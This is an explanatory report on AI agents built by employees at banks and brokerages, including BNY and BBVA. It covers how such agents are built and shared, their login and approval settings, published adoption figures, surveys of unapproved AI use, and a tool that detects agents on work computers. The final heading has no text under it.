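# AI Agents Built by Employees in Banks and Brokerages

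## What an employee-built agent is and how one is made

An employee-built agent is AI software that an employee, rather than a central technology department, sets up for their own or their team's work. In a bank or brokerage, the builder may be a credit analyst, a compliance officer or a client adviser. Builders do not need to know how to program. They describe a job in ordinary sentences, attach documents, and connect the agent to email or to one of the firm's databases. Some firms supply the tools and encourage staff to use them, but staff also bring in tools that their firm has never approved.

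An employee who builds an agent is usually called a citizen developer, a term for employees outside the technology department who build software for business use. In its December 2025 brochure *Banking sector overview*, the consultancy KPMG predicts that citizen developers will create workflows, customer screens and compliance checks alongside banks' IT teams. KPMG has an interest in banks believing this, but the tools exist, and some now come with ordinary office software.

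### How an agent differs from a chatbot, a prompt and a script

An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that plans steps and uses tools, such as search, email or a database, to complete a task. It works in a loop in which the model receives the task and generates text naming an action, such as a database search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the result, and the model then selects another action or stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a prompt by this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

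A plain chatbot produces a reply, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent also acts, which is how *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes the two. A saved prompt is only text that someone keeps and pastes into a chatbot again later.

Banks have long used robotic process automation, in which bots click through application screens according to rules that someone wrote in advance. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) places these bots at one end of a scale and agents at the other, based on how much of a task the software decides while running and how much its designer decided beforehand. A bot does the same thing every time and breaks when a screen layout changes. An agent can cope with the new layout, but nobody can list its steps in advance. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid compared ten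 agent products for the innovation laboratory of a global bank and found that most of the business systems they saw were in between, with a fixed order of steps and a language model filling in some of them.

Definitions also differ on how much a program must do to count as an agent. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, describes agents in its 2026 guidance, *GenAI*, as systems that plan, decide and act toward a goal without predefined rules. The bank in the study by Ali and colleagues has a stricter test, which requires a system to work out its own sequence of actions and change the state of other systems through them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, similarly requires write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls unaided. A program that only answers questions from a folder of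 loan agreements fails both the bank's test and the index's, but Microsoft sells such programs as agents. A firm's count of its agents can therefore include many programs that cannot alter anything.

### A credit analyst builds an agent

A low-code builder lets people assemble an agent from written instructions, menus and ready-made connections, with little or no programming. Such builders are now the norm. Ali and colleagues compared ten products and listed only Letta and Portia AI as purely for programmers. The builders that Microsoft and OpenAI sell to companies illustrate the process of building an agent.

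Suppose a credit analyst at a bank monitors loans to companies. Each loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. Every quarter the borrowers send in their accounts, and the analyst wants help checking them against the covenants.

She starts with written instructions. In Agent Builder, the simpler of Microsoft's two products, she types a description of the agent she wants into a chat box. According to Microsoft, the software turns her description into a name, some suggested questions and a set of instructions of up to 8,000 characters, all of which she can edit. She can try the agent in a test tab as she works. At this point the agent has a role and some rules but none of the bank's documents, and access rights are not yet involved.

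The analyst can attach up to 20 sources to her agent, including folders in SharePoint, Microsoft's shared file store, and, with the right licence, her Outlook mail and Teams chats. She may add some sources without meaning to. If she asks for an agent that summarises her daily emails, for example, the agent-building software attaches her mailbox automatically. The agent can then search the loan agreements and answer from them, using the access rights of whoever is asking. According to Microsoft's *Share and manage agents*, a colleague who cannot open a folder gets answers that leave out its contents. However, when the analyst shares the agent with named colleagues, she can have the software share the underlying files too, if she has the right to share them. Those colleagues keep access to the files even if she later removes their access to the agent.

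Next she wants the agent to use the loan-monitoring database and to send email. Microsoft points users to its fuller product, Copilot Studio, for actions in outside services. There she chooses whose login the agent uses for the database, the choice with the largest consequences. If the agent uses each colleague's own login, a colleague without database access gets no data from it. If it uses hers, the colleague can read, and perhaps change, whatever her account can. Microsoft allows both by default and warns that using the builder's login can expose data or powers that the user should not have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes much the same choice, between each user's account and a shared connection belonging to the agent. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account (one that belongs to a system rather than a person) for the shared connection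 and to limit its access to what the agent needs.

She also decides whether the agent needs human approval, meaning that a person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. In OpenAI's product, approval is the default for anything that sends, edits or deletes, but the builder can switch it to "Never ask" for at least some apps. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a comparable switch for individual tools in Copilot Studio as still in development. OpenAI's product can also restrict what the agent requests from an app, for instance by letting it email only addresses at one company. The restriction does not cover what the app sends back. Even if an analyst forbade the agent to search her mail for the word "confidential", a search for a borrower's name could still return a confidential message.

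The agent described so far runs only when someone opens it, but a trigger can start it automatically. As Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains, the analyst picks an event, such as a new file in a folder or a set time. When the event occurs, Copilot Studio sends the agent a message with the details and any extra instructions she has written, and the agent acts on it. Because nobody is there to sign in, the trigger uses her login, as must every action that requires one. She sees a warning about this before she publishes, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*. Because of this login requirement, Microsoft cautions, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail if administrators enforce the safer login setting by forbidding builders' logins. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) similarly notes that agents working in the chat service Slack generally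 rely on shared or builder-configured connections, because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in.

The last step is to share the agent. A new agent in Agent Builder is private, but the analyst can share it with named colleagues without approval, and with everyone in the bank by link unless an administrator has blocked that. If the administrator tightens the rule later, agents already shared stay open until someone changes them. Publishing an agent to a wider audience through Copilot Studio may require approval. OpenAI lets administrators set separate permissions for building agents, publishing them, and publishing them with the builder's own connections attached. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use an agent with the builder's connections may be able to see data or take actions "as the creator". If the analyst moves to another job, she cannot transfer her Agent Builder agent to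 a successor herself, because Microsoft has administrators reassign owners.

These settings control access, meaning what an account can technically open or change, but not authority, meaning what the bank has entrusted the employee to do. An analyst's account may well be able to open loan files she isn't supposed to read, because nobody restricted the folder's permissions, and until now she has stayed out of them because she understands the limits of her job. An agent on her login can open the same files but lacks that judgment. FINRA lists among the risks of agents that they may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority.

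### Four versions of the same agent

How much the analyst's agent matters to the bank depends on which of the steps she takes. Four versions of the agent serve as reference points.

| Version | What it does | Whose access it uses | Who can catch a mistake first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Finds the debt limit in a borrower's loan agreement | The person asking | The person reading the answer |
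| Drafting | Compares new accounts with the limit and drafts an email querying a breach | The user's or the analyst's, as she chose | The analyst, before she sends the email |
| Updating | Enters the debt ratio, and whether the borrower kept its promise, in the loan-monitoring system | The user's or the analyst's, as she chose | Whoever approves the entry, if she left approval on |
| Scheduled | Does this at 7 a.m. each weekday for all accounts that arrived overnight | The analyst's, or a shared account | Perhaps nobody, until someone relies on the record |

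*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) grades agents along similar lines, from observing to executing, and other authors have formal scales of their own.

The larger jump is from drafting to updating. If the analyst notices a wrong ratio in a draft email, she can fix it in a minute. The same ratio entered in the monitoring system becomes the bank's record, and colleagues who never saw the agent will take it as fact. Ali and colleagues write that their bank's definition depends on whether other systems are changed, because errors then spread into records, workflows and later decisions.

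When an agent runs on a schedule, no one is there to watch it. Human approval is also weaker, because a request sent at 7 a.m. may wait for hours, and a builder who wants the work done by nine has an obvious reason to turn the requests off. Copilot Studio keeps a step-by-step record of what a triggered agent did, but somebody has to read it for it to help. Even so, a scheduled agent that sends the analyst a private summary each morning can do less harm than one that writes to the database whenever a colleague asks. Scheduled agents are not unusual. In an OpenAI tutorial, a salesperson builds an agent that every weekday reads a calendar, saves a briefing on each meeting in SharePoint and emails a summary.

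### Approved, central and shadow agents

The analyst's agent could exist in a bank on quite different terms, and published accounts often run these together.

A bank may have an agent platform, a firm-run system where staff build and run agents and which controls the models, data and tools those agents can use. BNY, a large US bank that holds and administers assets for other institutions, has a platform called Eliza. OpenAI (2025), whose models BNY uses, describes it in a customer story. Employees must complete training before they get access. At first they could build agents only for themselves, but certain teams and roles can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. Several boards of lawyers, security staff, engineers and others review new uses of AI, and one of these boards does another review before anything goes into production. OpenAI does not say that a board reviews every private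 agent.

Agents that a technology department builds are different, because professional developers write them and can test them before release. BNY also has what it calls digital employees, which do work such as validating payment instructions. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that they have their own logins, email addresses and human managers. Neither Forrester nor OpenAI says explicitly who builds them, but they clearly differ from an agent that uses an analyst's login. OpenAI's story does not clearly separate agents built by employees from those built by a technology department. One of its main examples, an assistant that cuts the legal review of a contract from four hours to one, came out of work between departments and the bank's central AI Hub, but it appears alongside praise for what employees build on their own.

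Regulators' categories do not distinguish employee-built agents either. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert's account of what FINRA's staff heard from brokerages, sorts agents by function, such as conversation, fraud detection, process automation and trade execution. The credit analyst's agent would be classed first as conversational and later as process automation, and neither label would show that she had made it herself.

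A shadow agent is one that people use for work but that the firm has not approved or does not know about. An example is an outside company's agent that the analyst installs on her work laptop and points at the loan folder. Canale and Soulis observe that such agents act with the full rights of the person at the keyboard, and that a home-made one may be a script of a few dozen lines that does not appear on any list of installed products. The line between shadow and approved agents is not always clear. An agent that the analyst builds in the bank's own copy of Copilot Studio runs on an approved product, and administrators can find it. But the bank may never have considered the agent itself or entered it in its inventory, the register that gives each AI system an owner, a purpose and a risk rating.

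### Who checks whom

Banks divide the job of catching such things among three lines of defence, defined in *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors. The first is the business line, which is responsible for the risks it takes. The second is made up of risk management, which measures and monitors risk across the whole bank independently of the business, and compliance, which handles the legal risk of breaking rules. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other arrangements work and reports to the board of directors, which has overall responsibility for the bank.

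The credit analyst and her manager belong to the first line. If she builds the agent, uses it and approves its actions herself, independent review depends on the second line knowing that the agent exists. Risk and compliance staff can set conditions for the whole platform, for example that no agent may write to the loan-monitoring system without approval. Auditors can later check a sample of agents to see whether the condition held, but they are supposed to stay out of setting it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised its version of the model in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards wherever a head of audit takes on second-line work, so that auditors do not judge their own decisions.

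A bank's outside supervisor does not inspect every spreadsheet or agent. The Basel Committee notes that sound governance may let supervisors rely more on a bank's internal processes, so supervisors have to judge the quality of those processes. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each US brokerage to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. FINRA has no separate rulebook for AI and holds that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool a firm uses.

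## What firms and surveys report about numbers

Two banks have published figures on what their employees build. BNY reports that about 20,000 employees build agents on Eliza, its agent platform. BBVA, a Spanish bank, reports about 20,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. Neither figure shows how many agents are in use on a given day. OpenAI, which sells to both banks, has publicised both figures.

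### How many people build agents at BNY

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that 20,000 BNY employees were "actively building agents". BNY's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists 48,100 full-time employees at the end of that month, so the builders made up about 42% of the staff. BNY later reported higher shares. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives "nearly 50%", and *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026), an account of the bank's April results call by the trade publication PYMNTS, gives more than 50%.

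The share of BNY's staff building agents may have gone from "nearly" half to "more than" half without any new builders, because the bank's full-time staff fell to 47,200 by the end of March 2026. If the number of builders stayed at 24,000, their share would have risen from 49.9% in December to 50.8% in March.

Forrester, a research firm that worked with BNY for months, gave a lower figure in May 2026, saying that more than one in three employees had built a custom agent. The share probably did not fall. Forrester's figure may be as old as the annual report, because its count of AI solutions in production, a little over 160, matches the total in that report, although BNY had about 220 by the time Forrester published.

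The 20,000 figure seems to be older than OpenAI's story. BNY slides on a North Carolina state retirement website list more than 20,000 employees who "have built custom GPTs" and more than 80 solutions in production. BNY had 117 solutions on September 30, 2025, up 75% from the quarter before, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*. That implies about 67 at the end of June, so the slides' count of 80 probably dates from that summer. By December, the description had changed from employees who "have built" something to employees "actively building", which would exclude someone who made one GPT at a hackathon and never opened it again.

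Not all of these builders are citizen developers. BNY's annual report describes training for "both engineers and employees without a technical background" but does not give the number of builders in each group.

The bank has also worked hard to increase this number. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* describes how, once everyone had access to Eliza, the bank shifted to encouraging employees to build their own agents. OpenAI describes a "Make AI a Habit Month" of daily seven-minute lessons, after which the number of agents people were building rose by 46%. Some of those agents must have been practice exercises, so a count taken after such a campaign reflects the campaign as well as the need for agents.

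Most builders at BNY have had little training. Forrester counted more than 1,400 graduates in 2025 of the bank's 40-hour course, which requires each participant to finish a working prototype. Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, a supplier's case study, gives a newer total of roughly 2,300 since April 2025. Even if every graduate still builds agents, they are only about a tenth of the builders. BNY reports 171,000 hours of AI learning in 2025, of which 1,400 graduates would account for 56,000. The rest averages about two and a half hours for each of the other employees.

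### What 20,000 builders and 160 solutions count

Besides its number of builders, BNY publishes totals for "solutions" and "digital employees." According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), the bank defines a solution as a bundle of agents and a digital employee as a solution with its own login. Its annual report lists 160 solutions and 134 digital employees but doesn't make clear whether the 160 solutions include the digital employees.

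| Date | Staff building agents | AI solutions in production | Digital employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Not given | 117 | Not given | American Banker |
| December 2025 | 20,000 | More than 125 | Not given | OpenAI |
| 2025 annual report | Nearly 50% | 160 | 134 | BNY |
| April 2026 | More than 50% | About 220 | About 140 | PYMNTS |
| May 2026 | More than one in three | More than 160 | More than 130 | Forrester |

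BNY reports the largest total, over 400 "AI-enabled solutions" in production, on its *Technology & Innovation* page. These range from predictive analytics to anomaly detection, and BNY has been building such tools for more than five years, so many of them may not be agents. An earlier regional version of the page listed 125 under the same description. The increase could be due to rapid growth, a broader count or both. The earlier version also listed 20,000 employees building agents, while the current one lists only "thousands".

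BNY's 20,000 builders and 160 production solutions work out to one solution for every 125 builders, but this ratio is not a failure rate. An agent that an employee keeps private or shares with a few colleagues can be useful every day without becoming a production solution. A production solution may also be built without any citizen developers. Microsoft describes the bank's first dedicated payment digital employee as the joint work of an operations team and BNY's engineers.

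The example of the credit analyst from the previous section shows how much the possible counts differ. Suppose she builds five agents, abandons four, and shares the fifth with ten colleagues who all use it. The bank then reviews that agent and approves it as an official tool. She has added one to the number of builders, five to agents created, one to agents in use, one to approved use cases, and eleven to users, including herself.

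For oversight, the gap between BNY's 20,000 builders and its 160 approved solutions matters more than either number. Microsoft describes a wall display at BNY's headquarters that shows sixteen steps between an idea and a working agent, including review boards and model risk evaluations. BNY can plausibly take a few hundred projects through these steps, but it is hard to see how it could do so for every agent that 20,000 people make. OpenAI's account of private agents suggests that BNY relies on the platform's general controls for those. If so, specialists have individually reviewed roughly 160 solutions, and as many as 20,000 people may have made agents that specialists have not reviewed.

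### BBVA's custom GPTs

OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) confirms that by November 2025 BBVA employees had created more than 20,000 custom GPTs and frequently used around 4,000 of them. This gap is unsurprising, since a custom GPT takes a few minutes to make, but it means that a count of agents created can overstate the number in frequent use by a factor of five.

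In May 2024, BBVA began handing out about 3,000 licences for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Within five months, employees had made nearly 3,000 GPTs, Pombo Nartallo reports in *BBVA sparks a wave of innovation among its employees*. BBVA, which later gave its starting number as 3,300 licences, says it then expanded to 11,000. Its 20,000 GPTs amount to nearly two per licence. BBVA has not reported how many people built them, and a few enthusiasts may have made a large share.

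OpenAI then announced a rollout to all 120,000 employees in 25 countries. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 100,000 were using ChatGPT Enterprise. It again reported more than 20,000 GPTs, with about 4,000 in frequent use. OpenAI most likely reused its November figures for GPTs, since it is hard to believe that their number barely changed while the number of users rose ninefold. Otherwise, some 90,000 new users built almost nothing, and the first 11,000 were a very unusual group.

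The figures for active use have similar problems. In autumn 2024, when BBVA had 3,000 licences, 83% of licensed staff used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI gave the same figure a year later. BBVA also reported that more than 80% used it daily. In June 2026 the share of active users was over 70%, which OpenAI's story labels monthly in one place and weekly in another. The label matters because weekly use would mean staff rely on the tool far more than monthly use would. A lower share is to be expected once a tool goes to all staff and not only to those who were keen to have it.

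Many of BBVA's GPTs would not meet the stricter definitions of an agent. In a webinar hosted by OpenAI, a BBVA speaker describes a custom GPT as a knowledge base with instructions, which colleagues can reuse. This matches the version of the credit analyst's agent that answers questions. OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) explains that GPTs can also have custom actions, which connect them to other systems, so some of BBVA's may do more.

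OpenAI's example GPTs mostly read documents and draft text. Credit Analysis Pro GPT extracts material from companies' annual reports, sustainability disclosures and press coverage for risk analysts. Another GPT drafts replies for a nine-person legal team that receives about 40,000 questions a year from branch managers. OpenAI does not describe either as changing records in other systems. BNY also uses the term "custom GPTs" in its slides for what its 20,000 employees have built, so it is also unclear whether the larger part of BNY's count consists of agents. Across the whole market, Forrester considers most products sold as agents "agentish at best", meaning a language model with some instructions and a few tools.

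### Firms that report AI use but no employee building

Other firms also publish large numbers, but these measure different things. Barclays uses Anthropic's model Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, and Citadel, an investment firm, uses it for financial modelling, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). A single central system could handle all of Barclays' emails, so the number is not evidence that employees built agents.

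Anthropic also counts the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest US companies by revenue, among its customers. They include JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and Wells Fargo. This doesn't show how widely each bank uses Anthropic's products, since access could be limited to one team of engineers or every employee could have a tool for building agents. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that major US banks are giving agents operational jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management, but an agent's job doesn't show who built it.

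Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). That number looks more like BNY's, but it covers professional programmers, so on this evidence none of them counts as a citizen developer. MUFG, a Japanese bank, built its own alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

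Goldman Sachs had urged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but by November 2026 it was restricting Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. The restriction applies to tools for writing code, so Goldman's staff may still be able to assemble agents in other ways. Even so, the case is a reason not to extrapolate the trend in BNY's figures to the industry, because the number of employees who build agents depends heavily on what management permits, and management can withdraw permission quickly.

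There is less evidence on brokerages and wealth managers. BNY, the largest clearing firm for US brokerages, settles trades and holds assets on their behalf, and it also runs a wealth management business. Its count of builders presumably includes employees in both businesses, but BNY gives no breakdown.

### Surveys of firms

FINRA has found that 25% of its member firms report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. This is the most useful survey figure for brokerages because it comes from their regulator rather than a software vendor. It does not measure employee-built agents, but since agents run on generative AI, the share of brokerages that know their staff build them and would report it should be below 25%, possibly far below. This limit does not cover agents that firms don't know about.

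The 25% figure also gives a brokerage with ten employees the same weight as one with ten thousand. If large firms adopt generative AI sooner, which seems likely, far more than 25% of the industry's employees work at a firm that uses it. FINRA also examines its members, which gives them some reason to answer carefully, but they may also have a reason to leave out anything they do not yet supervise.

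Other surveys produce higher numbers. One example is PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The 51% need not conflict with FINRA's figure, since a pilot is a much lower bar than regular use and FINRA's figure covers brokerages rather than banks. The 51% would include both BNY and a bank where one central team is trying out one agent.

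Consultancies' surveys are weaker evidence still. CIO Dive reports an Accenture survey in which 57% of banking executives expect agents to be fully embedded in risk, compliance, audit and fraud work within three years, and 56% expect broad adoption in credit assessment and loan processing. In a Capgemini survey, nearly 50% of banks and insurers were creating roles to supervise agents. CIO Dive gives no sample size for either survey. Accenture and Capgemini both advise banks on installing this technology, and the Accenture figures are forecasts.

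OpenAI's 2025 review of business customers draws on usage logs, which are better evidence than opinions. OpenAI found that about 20% of ChatGPT Enterprise messages went through a custom GPT or a Project, which is a similar saved arrangement of files and instructions. Weekly users of the two had grown about nineteenfold since the start of the year. The data cover all industries and do not separate GPTs made by individual employees from those made by a central team. They still help put the figures in the 20,000s in proportion, because about four in five messages were ordinary chat even after that growth.

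### The benefits that banks claim

BBVA's best-known claim is that ChatGPT saves each employee about three hours a week. The bank words this more carefully than OpenAI does, writing that employees "report" saving nearly three hours on routine tasks. The estimate dates from the first few thousand licences, but OpenAI still used it in June 2026, as "saved per employee, per week", next to a total of 100,000 users. Nothing supports applying it to all of those users, which would imply 300,000 hours saved a week, or the working time of about 7,500 people. Early users tend to have the most to gain, and people are not good at estimating how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT. The estimate also covers everything employees do with ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the GPTs they build.

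BBVA also has a figure for a single tool, an assistant built inside the bank and used by more than 3,000 employees in Peru. It has cut the time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to about one. OpenAI calls this an improvement of roughly 80%, although the two times imply 87%. In November 2025 OpenAI summarised BBVA's gains as "80%+" in "workflow tests", but by June the figure had become "up to 80%" in selected workflows, a maximum rather than a minimum. Neither version includes the share of answers that were right, so it is unclear whether the faster answers are a gain.

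One of BNY's digital employees, a payment agent, reads the address on a cross-border transaction and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, which country's York it refers to. It then submits the corrected payment for a person to review. According to Microsoft, validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft does not give the starting number, the dates or a comparison with similar work done without an agent. It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the reviewer's time, which matters because Microsoft mentions that reviewers sent back some of the agent's responses, which the team attributed to old habits.

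Repetition has made such claims look better established than they are. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) lists the fall of nearly 80% among its highlights as fact, but it draws on Microsoft's case study, which relies on BNY. The figure can therefore appear in three publications without anyone outside the bank having measured it. Forrester, which had BNY speak at its conference, does not provide independent confirmation either. Its article calls the bank's approach "working" based on BNY's adoption numbers and financial results.

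Some claims are projections. Amalgamated Bank and FIS, a financial software company, expect their anti-money-laundering agent to cut the time needed to investigate a case by about 98%, according to PYMNTS's article on Anthropic's customers.

The scale is easier to judge for the contract review assistant that BNY's AI Hub helped to build, because OpenAI reports both the volume of work and the time saved. If its figures are right, the assistant saves three hours on each of more than 3,000 vendor agreements a year, or about 9,000 hours, which is roughly the work of five full-time employees. That saving matters to a legal department but is small for a bank of 48,000 people.

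On its April results call, BNY reported that AI had made client onboarding more than 20% faster and sped up the resolution of compliance work by over 30%. PYMNTS described AI as a "present-day margin engine". Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, was more cautious. He said on the call that AI was "starting to contribute" to financial performance and warned that no single metric gives a complete picture (Benzinga, *Full Transcript*, 2026). The finance chief attributed the quarter's growth largely to client activity, higher market values, a weaker dollar and reinvestment at higher yields. In their prepared remarks, neither man gave a dollar figure for what AI had saved.

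The effect of agents on staff numbers is also unclear. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that BNY had about 53,400 employees in 2023 and 48,100 at the end of 2025, and that people used to do some of the digital employees' jobs. But the bank had 51,000 employees by the end of March 2025, around the time its operations staff and engineers built the first payment digital employee, so nearly half of the fall happened before that agent could have had much effect.

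None of these figures measures the results of agents that employees built on their own. The reported time savings come from either general use of ChatGPT or tools that a bank developed and supported centrally. BNY could probably supply some of the missing numbers because, according to OpenAI, Eliza automatically tags agents and records their use. The most informative figure would be the number of employee-built agents that ran in the past month, with separate counts for those that only answer questions and those that can change something.

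## How much goes unapproved, and how it is found

A bank can count the agents on its own platform, but it has no register of shadow agents, and nobody has a reliable count of them across banks. Researchers and security companies estimate unapproved AI use by surveying staff or by monitoring their computers and web traffic. Roughly half of finance staff admit to using AI tools without approval. Most of this evidence is about chatbots rather than agents.

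### What staff admit in surveys

LexisNexis' *GenAI in investment banking* (2026) reports that 53% of finance professionals use generative AI tools without formal approval and that 60% pay for personal tools themselves, although nearly eight in ten firms have a policy on generative AI. The 53% is the most direct figure for finance, and it comes from a company that sells research databases and AI tools to banks.

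The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks. LexisNexis' *2026 Future of Work* (2026) gives exactly the same share for all 1,400 professionals in its survey, who work in over 20 industries, while LexisNexis' *The Future of AI in Financial Services* (2026) gives "nearly half" for finance. If the 1,400 were spread evenly across industries, fewer than 70 would work in finance, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey therefore can't be used to rank finance above or below other industries.

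Results also depend heavily on the question. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 workers used AI tools they had found themselves, but some may have had their manager's approval. The security company UpGuard surveyed 1,020 employees in the US and UK in summer 2025. According to SC Media, over 80% had used unapproved AI and 50% did so regularly. Finance teams were less likely than marketing and sales teams to be regular users, but these teams worked in all kinds of companies, not just financial firms. UpGuard recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they are probably more comfortable with new software than the average bank employee. UpGuard and LexisNexis both have products to sell to firms that worry about unapproved tools, so they benefit from a broad question and a high figure.

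Employees have reasons to keep quiet. They may fear discipline, especially in an industry where regulators have fined firms over unapproved messaging apps. They may also lose credit for their work. American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders* describes a study in which managers gave better evaluations when team members concealed their use of ChatGPT. Some people also break the rules without knowing it, which no survey can detect.

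The largest survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), is also the most independent. A university team ran it on its own, although KPMG paid part of the cost. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page gives the sample as more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, across all industries. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and 57% said they hid their use of AI. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many of the breaches presumably concern other rules, such as those on confidential data.

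In a poll of 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff, reported by TechIntelPro, 51% said they connect unapproved AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. This is the closest survey figure to a measure of shadow agents. Such a connection can let a chatbot take actions in those systems, but the question would also cover a note-taking app linked to a calendar.

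Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations. All but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people did it, but none reported unapproved agents. Managers may find out about such agents late. One said that staff had built their own document-search systems and that management heard about them only when the builders wanted to share them.

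### What monitoring software records

Netskope's software filters and logs employees' web traffic, so its figures don't depend on what employees admit. Among its customers in finance, 36% of people used personal AI apps, 79% used apps managed by their firm, and 15% used both. These must be shares of the people who use generative AI, not of all staff, because 36 plus 79 minus 15 is 100. CFOtech India's *Regulated data dominates AI breaches in finance sector* (2026) adds that 70% of users at these firms actively used generative AI, so about a quarter of everyone monitored used a personal app. Across all industries, Netskope found that a higher share of AI users, 47%, used personal apps.

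A quarter is about half the share LexisNexis found, partly because a survey picks up occasional use, and use on an analyst's own phone, which Netskope cannot log. Netskope's customers have also already bought a product for controlling unapproved use, so the average bank may well have more of it.

The data on agents are cruder. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), also from a security vendor, draws on logs from 222 companies in various industries. It reports that 79.7% of the financial firms among them used platforms for building agents, such as Copilot Studio. A firm could be counted even if only one team had tried such a platform, and the figure does not separate approved use from unapproved use.

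Smarsh, a company that sells monitoring of business communications, surveyed 2,000 UK finance and insurance staff. Many did not believe that their organisation could fully monitor the risks of what AI produces (Bacudo, 2026, *UK finance staff use generative AI daily, survey finds*).

### Tools that agents leave behind

Agents are harder to find than chatbots, partly because they build things. Shadow IT, meaning technology that staff use without the IT department's approval, used to be mostly products that someone adopted. An agent with access to a computer can also write scripts, schedule them, install software and set up connections to other systems. Canale and Soulis call the adopted tool first-order shadow IT and the things an agent leaves behind second-order. If one of those things is itself an agent, it can create a third order without anyone asking for it.

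Suppose a credit analyst asks an unapproved agent on her laptop to tidy up her files of borrowers' accounts. The agent writes a script that renames the files and schedules it to run every night. A month later she removes the agent, but the script keeps running and doesn't appear on any list of installed products.

Canale and Soulis put the argument into a simple model of how many such leftovers a firm has:

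X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here X is the stock of leftovers in a given month, A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of leftovers each of these employees creates per month. The firm retires a share δ of the stock each month. A fraction φ of the stock can create more leftovers, at a rate of σ each. The stock levels off if δ is larger than σφ, but if σφ is larger, it grows exponentially, however few employees the firm has.

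In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, leftovers reproduce at 10% a month while the firm retires 5%, so their number doubles in about 14 months. If the firm retires 15% instead, the number levels off at ten per employee, still ten times the level without agents. They chose these figures for illustration. The result depends on σ, and they know of no measurement of it. The second order is plausible because many agents are built to write scripts. The third is speculative, because most leftover scripts do the same job every night and create nothing, and a bank would eventually run out of tasks worth automating.

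### How a detector looks for agents on a work computer

To find unapproved agents, Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows computers every hour. When it finds one, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge, but it does not block the agent. It does not read prompts or documents, but it does build up a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. French law, for example, requires employers with at least fifty staff to consult the works council before introducing such monitoring.

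The program looks for six kinds of trace:

- the name, location and digital signature of a program
- what a running program starts, such as other programs or system commands
- the outside services it contacts
- installation records
- configuration files and settings
- the history that Windows keeps of what has run

Canale and Soulis sort agents into nine classes by how they are packaged and run. The classes range from commercial products, such as desktop apps, coding assistants and AI browsers, to home-made agents and the connectors that give agents access to tools. Models that run on the laptop form another class. Commercial products are much easier to find than home-made agents. Claude Code left all six kinds of trace on the test computer, while a short home-made script left only two, a connection to an AI service and the commands it ran.

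Those two traces are hard to interpret because plenty of ordinary software also contacts an outside service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioural twin" of an agent if it does the same things but connects to a non-AI service. A rule based only on behaviour has to flag both or neither. Agent Detector therefore checks the other end of each connection against a catalogue with 184 entries for AI services. If a program contacts one of these services and runs commands, Agent Detector labels the program a probable agent. Like the lists in antivirus software, the catalogue needs constant updating.

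### How often it was right

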